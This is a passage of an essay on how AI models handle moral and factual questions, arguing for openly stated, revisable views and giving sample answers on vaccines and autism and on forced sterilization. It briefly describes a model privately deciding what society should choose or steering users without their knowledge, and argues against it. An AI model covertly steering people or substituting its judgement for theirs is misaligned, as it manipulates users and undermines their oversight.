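A model that relied on its own moral judgement might have done better in 1958, but it might also have confidently endorsed eugenics in 1920. In a passage of the October 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI objects to a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because the model would be replacing people's judgement with its own.

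A model in 1958 could have explained openly that the case against interracial marriage relied on false claims about race, and told users what couples in such marriages said about their lives. This would have given people reasons they could examine and reject, without the model hiding its view or steering anyone without their knowledge.

An AI system should plainly state moral views that have survived free argument, including argument from the people most affected. On questions where informed people still disagree, such as abortion or eating meat, it does better to explain what each side values and correct both sides' factual mistakes.

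### Two sample answers

A plain answer doesn't have to sound infallible. It can include what would change it, which is more useful than a general reminder that experts have been wrong before. Here is how a model might answer someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism:

> No. Large studies in several countries have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no more autism among the vaccinated. The CDC changed its web page in November 2025 to question this, but it had no new study showing a link. Research can't exclude a tiny effect, and some vaccines have been studied more than others. There would be good reason to reconsider if several large, well-run studies by separate teams found more autism among vaccinated children.

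The answer starts with "no" and limits its caveats to what is actually uncertain. It also mentions the CDC's change, because a user who later finds the revised page might otherwise think the model had hidden the change.

For a moral question, the model has to name the kind of argument that would matter, because no study could settle it. Someone might ask whether it was wrong for American states to sterilize people against their will:

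> Yes, the sterilization laws were wrong. Officials sterilized people without their consent, and often misjudged them as well. The genetics behind the laws was poor, but better genetics would not have justified them, because a person who might have a disabled child has the same right to control their own body as anyone else. Changing this answer would take a moral argument for overriding that right, one that its supporters would still accept if officials applied it to them. People still disagree about some harder cases, such as whether a court may approve sterilization for someone who cannot understand the choice.
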